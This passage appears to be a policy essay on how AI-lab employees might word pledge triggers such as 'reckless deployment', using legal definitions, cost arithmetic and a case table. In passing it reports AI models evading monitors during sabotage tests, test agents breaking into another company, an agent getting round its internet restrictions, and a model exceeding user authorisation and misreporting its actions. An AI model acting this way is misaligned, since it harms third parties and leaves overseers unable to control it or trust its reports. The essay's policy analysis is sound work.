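When a trigger combines a score threshold with a standard, the threshold decides ordinary cases. The standard covers a company that licenses the model to a partner, calls the launch a preview, or trains the model to score just below the threshold without making it less dangerous.

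Such a clause can change what the company does even if signatories are unsure how to apply it. In the earlier example, a walkout would cost the company $50 million, and holding a model capable of 85 down to 79 would cost it $30 million. Suppose that an outside evaluation, with the delay it causes, would cost $40 million. Under the bare rule, the cheapest course is to hold the score down. Now add the clause, and suppose it gives a 54% chance of a walkout if the company does that. The expected cost of evasion becomes

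30 + 0.54 × 50 = $57 million

and the company does better to pay for the evaluation. The threat is less effective if managers learn that few signatories would act on the clause. Only about a quarter of participants in the experiment on household rules condemned evasion of this kind. An explicit clause ought to raise that share, because evasion would then break the words too, but the experiment did not include one.

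Drafters have to choose whether a trigger depends on the company's purpose or on the effect of its action. A clause against steps taken "in order to avoid this pledge" requires evidence of intent, which outsiders seldom have. Workers who voted to unionise at Google DeepMind used a purpose test when they asked Google not to develop technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". Managers could reply that the primary purpose of a targeting system is to protect soldiers. An effect test avoids that argument, though signatories must still decide whether a preview open to a million people is "much the same thing" as a release.

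Drafters should also say that the clause can only add cases to those the rule covers. If signatories can use the rule's purpose to excuse a breach of its wording, someone can always argue that this particular model is harmless. The ban on leaving a dog in a parked car works partly because no judge can excuse the owner on the ground that the day was cool.

Drafters can block some ways of avoiding a rule without relying on anyone's judgement. The US Clean Air Act names nearly 200 hazardous pollutants and extends the list to chemical substances that contain one of them, which an expert can check in a laboratory. A pledge could likewise cover release "by the company or by any partner, subsidiary or licensee", and "any model made by further training" of one that has passed the threshold. Drafters can use specific wording like this for the workarounds they foresee, and add "by other means" to cover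 the rest.

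## Redrafting "reckless deployment" as a trigger

Drafters who want to try these hybrid forms could begin with the sentence that many worried employees would write first:

> We will stop work if the company recklessly deploys a model.

This redraft of "reckless deployment" is an exercise, not advice to sign anything. Suppose the signatories work at OpenAI, which publishes its risk ratings. Their agreed red line is that the company must not let a model that could do great harm act where nobody has checked it or can stop it.

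### What counts as deployment

A company can put a model to use in at least five ways. It can sell the model to the public, offer it to a few customers, let its own staff use it, run it in a test, or publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter the model. People usually call the first of these deployment, but they could disagree about the rest.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines deployment more narrowly than a worried employee might expect. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. That covers public releases, previews for a few customers and published weights. It excludes internal use, which the law deals with separately, and access given mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate the model. The second exclusion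 protects safety testers, but a lab could also claim that its preview customers are helping to evaluate the product. *SB 1047*, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a developer's own use of a model for most purposes other than training or evaluating it.

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers more. It applies to significant agents that only OpenAI staff use, if the agents substantially advance what AI can do, and it lets the company include models still in development. Signatories who disagreed about whether the test behind the Hugging Face break-in was a deployment could each have cited one of these texts in support.

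### What counts as reckless

"Reckless" has a legal meaning that drafters can borrow. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal laws, applies the word to a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. Under the code, a "person" can be a corporation.

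The definition requires knowledge of the risk and a serious departure from proper conduct, but not a bad outcome. A driver who races through a red light is reckless even if the junction is empty. Someone who should have noticed a risk but didn't is negligent, which is a lesser fault under the Code.

A knowledge requirement in a pledge would count against companies that test carefully and publish what they find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI can't deny knowing about this risk, but a lab that never ran the test could. Drafters can correct this by writing "knows or should know", which also covers negligence. They should also specify whose knowledge counts, because an engineer may report a danger that the chief executive never hears about.

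A lab can know about a risk without disregarding it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its safeguards. A manager could fairly say that the company had paid attention to the risk, but a signatory could reply that it released the model four weeks later.

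Signatories would also disagree about "substantial", even with the same figures in front of them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A signatory might be content with a failure rate of 8.5%, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

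1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The true risk is lower, since OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, but outsiders can't tell how much lower.

Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the reasons for taking it. A surgeon may knowingly take a substantial risk with a patient's life for a good purpose. Hawaii based its statute on the Code, and the state's official *Commentary on §702-206* uses the surgeon as an example and accepts that it is impossible to define precisely which risks the law forbids people to ignore. Executives at an AI company will say that their models help defenders find security flaws, or that a rival would take the same risk anyway. OpenAI's policy allows for the second argument. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't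 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Words about timing can narrow a trigger by accident. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have let a court halt a model's training if the danger was "present or impending". Wiblin objects in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year might not qualify. Signatories who care about unlikely disasters should say that a danger doesn't have to be likely or imminent to count.

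### A pure rule and a hybrid

The drafters could replace both vague words with a single fact:

> We will stop work if the company lets customers use a model that it has rated Critical in any category of its safety policy of 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. If a Critical rating triggered a walkout, anyone who read the company's announcements could apply the rule, but the company decides what to announce. OpenAI rates models by judging all the evidence, not just test scores, and its leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendation. The rule would give them a reason to choose High instead of Critical.

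A hybrid takes longer to read:

> 1. We will stop work if the company recklessly deploys a model. The company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use or copy the model, under any name, or runs the model with tools that can act on other computer systems, even in a test.
>
> 2. A deployment is always reckless if the company (a) runs a model with such tools and without monitoring that can stop the model, when it has rated the model High or Critical for cybersecurity or has not rated it; (b) lets customers use a new flagship model before rating it; or (c) publishes the weights of a model rated High or Critical.
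>
> 3. Any other deployment is reckless if the company knows or should know that it creates a similar danger, and goes ahead without adequate safeguards. The danger need not be likely or imminent. Three of our five named reviewers must agree that this clause applies.
>
> 4. Ratings are those in the policy of 15 April 2025. This pledge ends on 30 June 2027.

In every item in clause 2, a possibly dangerous model can act where nobody has checked it or can stop it. Reviewers can look for the same feature when they judge new cases under the catch-all clause. The drafters could have added a figure for the harm, but the published ones differ widely. California's law counts an incident that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI's policy refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and with such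 a figure signatories could have spent weeks arguing about what the same model might have done elsewhere.

### Six cases

The second column of the table gives the answer that the red line calls for, which other signatories might not share.

| Case | What the drafters want | "Reckless deployment" | Pure rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model rated Critical for cybersecurity goes on sale with its strongest cyber features restricted | Not met | Disputed | Met | Probably not met |
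| Test agents break into another company | Met | Disputed | Not met | Met if the run had no monitoring that could stop it |
| A few hundred customers get a preview of a flagship model that the company has not rated | Met | Disputed | Not met | Met |
| Staff use an unreleased, monitored model for AI research | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Probably not met |
| The company publishes the weights of a model rated High | Met | Disputed | Not met | Met |
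| The company cancels a release after safety tests | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The phrase "reckless deployment" alone gives a firm answer only when the company releases nothing. In the other five cases, signatories would argue about "deployment", "reckless" or both.

The first case is the release of GPT-6 Astra. The pure rule is over-inclusive here because it depends on what the model can do and ignores the safeguards. OpenAI monitored the model's use of tools, trained it to refuse harmful requests and gave the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first. Under the hybrid, the reviewers would decide the case and would find evidence on both sides. OpenAI set up a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute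 found in simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. "Probably not met" is therefore a guess about how three of five reviewers would weigh these conflicting results.

The second case is the Hugging Face break-in. The pure rule misses it because no customer was using the model. Item (a) of the hybrid includes unrated models because the break-in involved an unreleased prototype, which the company might not yet have rated. Whether the item applies depends on the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

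A later incident shows a gap in item (a). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Item (a) would not apply, because the run had monitoring that could stop it and that eventually led to the stop. Drafters who thought this too slow could add a time limit. OpenAI set one in August, when it said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

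In the third case, the pure rule fails because it depends on a rating that doesn't exist yet. The company could release a preview on Monday and rate the model Critical on Friday. Item (b) of the hybrid covers this case, and the words "under any name" cover relabelled releases. "Flagship" is still open to interpretation, since OpenAI could describe a strong model as a minor update.

Internal research is hard to judge because most signatories can't see it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state keeps them confidential, so they would not help the signatories. The hybrid treats internal research as deployment if the model has the tools that clause 1 describes. The reviewers would then need the company's records to tell whether the safeguards were adequate.

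The pure rule does not cover the published weights because the model is rated High, one level below the rule's "Critical" threshold. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The drafters could change "Critical" to "High", but OpenAI has treated models as High for cybersecurity since February 2026, so the rule would then cover a series of ordinary releases.

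None of the three wordings is triggered when the company cancels a release, which is the right result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not always stay within what users had authorised or accurately report what it had done. A trigger that punished OpenAI for cancelling the release would discourage it from testing. The signatories might still want to ask whether staff can use the shelved model and whether later versions behave the same way. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that staff might still use a model that customers can't. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will build later versions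 of GPT-6 on the same base model. If a later version behaved in the same way, OpenAI could not say that it didn't know of the risk.

The hybrid does well on these cases partly because its drafters knew about them. They wrote item (a) after the break-in, for example. A fairer test would use incidents that someone else invented, as Diver proposed for regulations.

### How the choice depends on the pledge

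The hybrid seems to come out best in the table, but some groups would do better with one of the shorter sentences, depending on what they want the pledge to do.

If they mainly want to send a public signal, the bare phrase is the best of the three. A newspaper reader understands "reckless deployment" at once but would need a paragraph of explanation for a Critical rating under an April 2025 policy. The vagueness does little harm because, as with the July letter, nobody has to decide later whether a trigger has been met.

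To deter the company, signatories have to make the forbidden act cost more than the alternative. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $100 million on test runs with tools and that a walkout would cost it $50 million. Monitoring those runs costs $20 million, so the threat is worth heeding if managers put the chance of a walkout above

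20 ÷ 50 = 40%

If the trigger were only "reckless deployment", a small shift in the signatories' opinions could reduce the chance from above that level to almost nothing. Item (a) would bring the chance much closer to certainty if the facts were public. Managers could also see from item (a) what to buy.

The pure rule is strongest when signatories need to act on the same day, because it relies on a fact that reaches everybody at once. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Signatories at every site would have had nearly four weeks' warning and a definite date. By contrast, the company did not describe the gap in its monitoring until 18 August, weeks after it disclosed the break-in. Signatories relying on item (a) would not have known in July whether to act, unless the reviewers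 had got the answer from the company.

A single team can manage with the bare sentence, but several hundred signatories at one company need the list and the reviewers. A pledge that covers several companies also needs terms that aren't specific to one of them, because other labs don't use OpenAI's ratings.

California's law offers some common vocabulary, but its category of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days, would make a poor trigger. Three of its four kinds require a death, an injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in could have qualified only under the fourth, and signatories would have had trouble agreeing that it did.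 They also wouldn't normally see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries.

A pledge that lasts a few weeks can rely on a company's current ratings, but those ratings soon become outdated. If staff had signed the pure rule in August 2026, GPT-6 Astra would have met its trigger in September and GPT-6.2 Astra would have met it again in November, by which time the trigger no longer identified an exceptional release. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the policy behind the ratings, so anyone who had signed a pledge based on the April 2025 text might have had to work out how its levels corresponded to the new ones. The catch-all clause would last longer than the list, which is a reason to keep it in any pledge meant to run for a year or more.

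An expiry date helps only if it doesn't come too often. Anthropic's draft bill would have ended each order to stop training after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. If a pledge lapsed that often, the organisers would spend most of their time collecting signatures. California's approach is less demanding. Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, and consider whether people outside the companies can verify them. Organisers could review the list every year in the same way and leave the rest of the text alone.

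The last factor is what a false alarm costs the signatories. Suppose a signatory considers a missed crossing as bad as losing 100 weeks' pay. If she has promised to strike for a week, a false alarm costs her one week's pay, and she should act once the probability of a crossing passes 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 1%. If she has promised to resign and expects to lose a year's pay, the threshold is 52 ÷ (52 + 100), or about 34%.

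Clause 3 of the hybrid, under which a danger can count without being likely, therefore suits a short strike but not a resignation. People who have promised to resign could delete that clause and keep the three listed items. Their commitment would then not cover unlisted dangers, but they would seldom give up their jobs over a disputed judgement.
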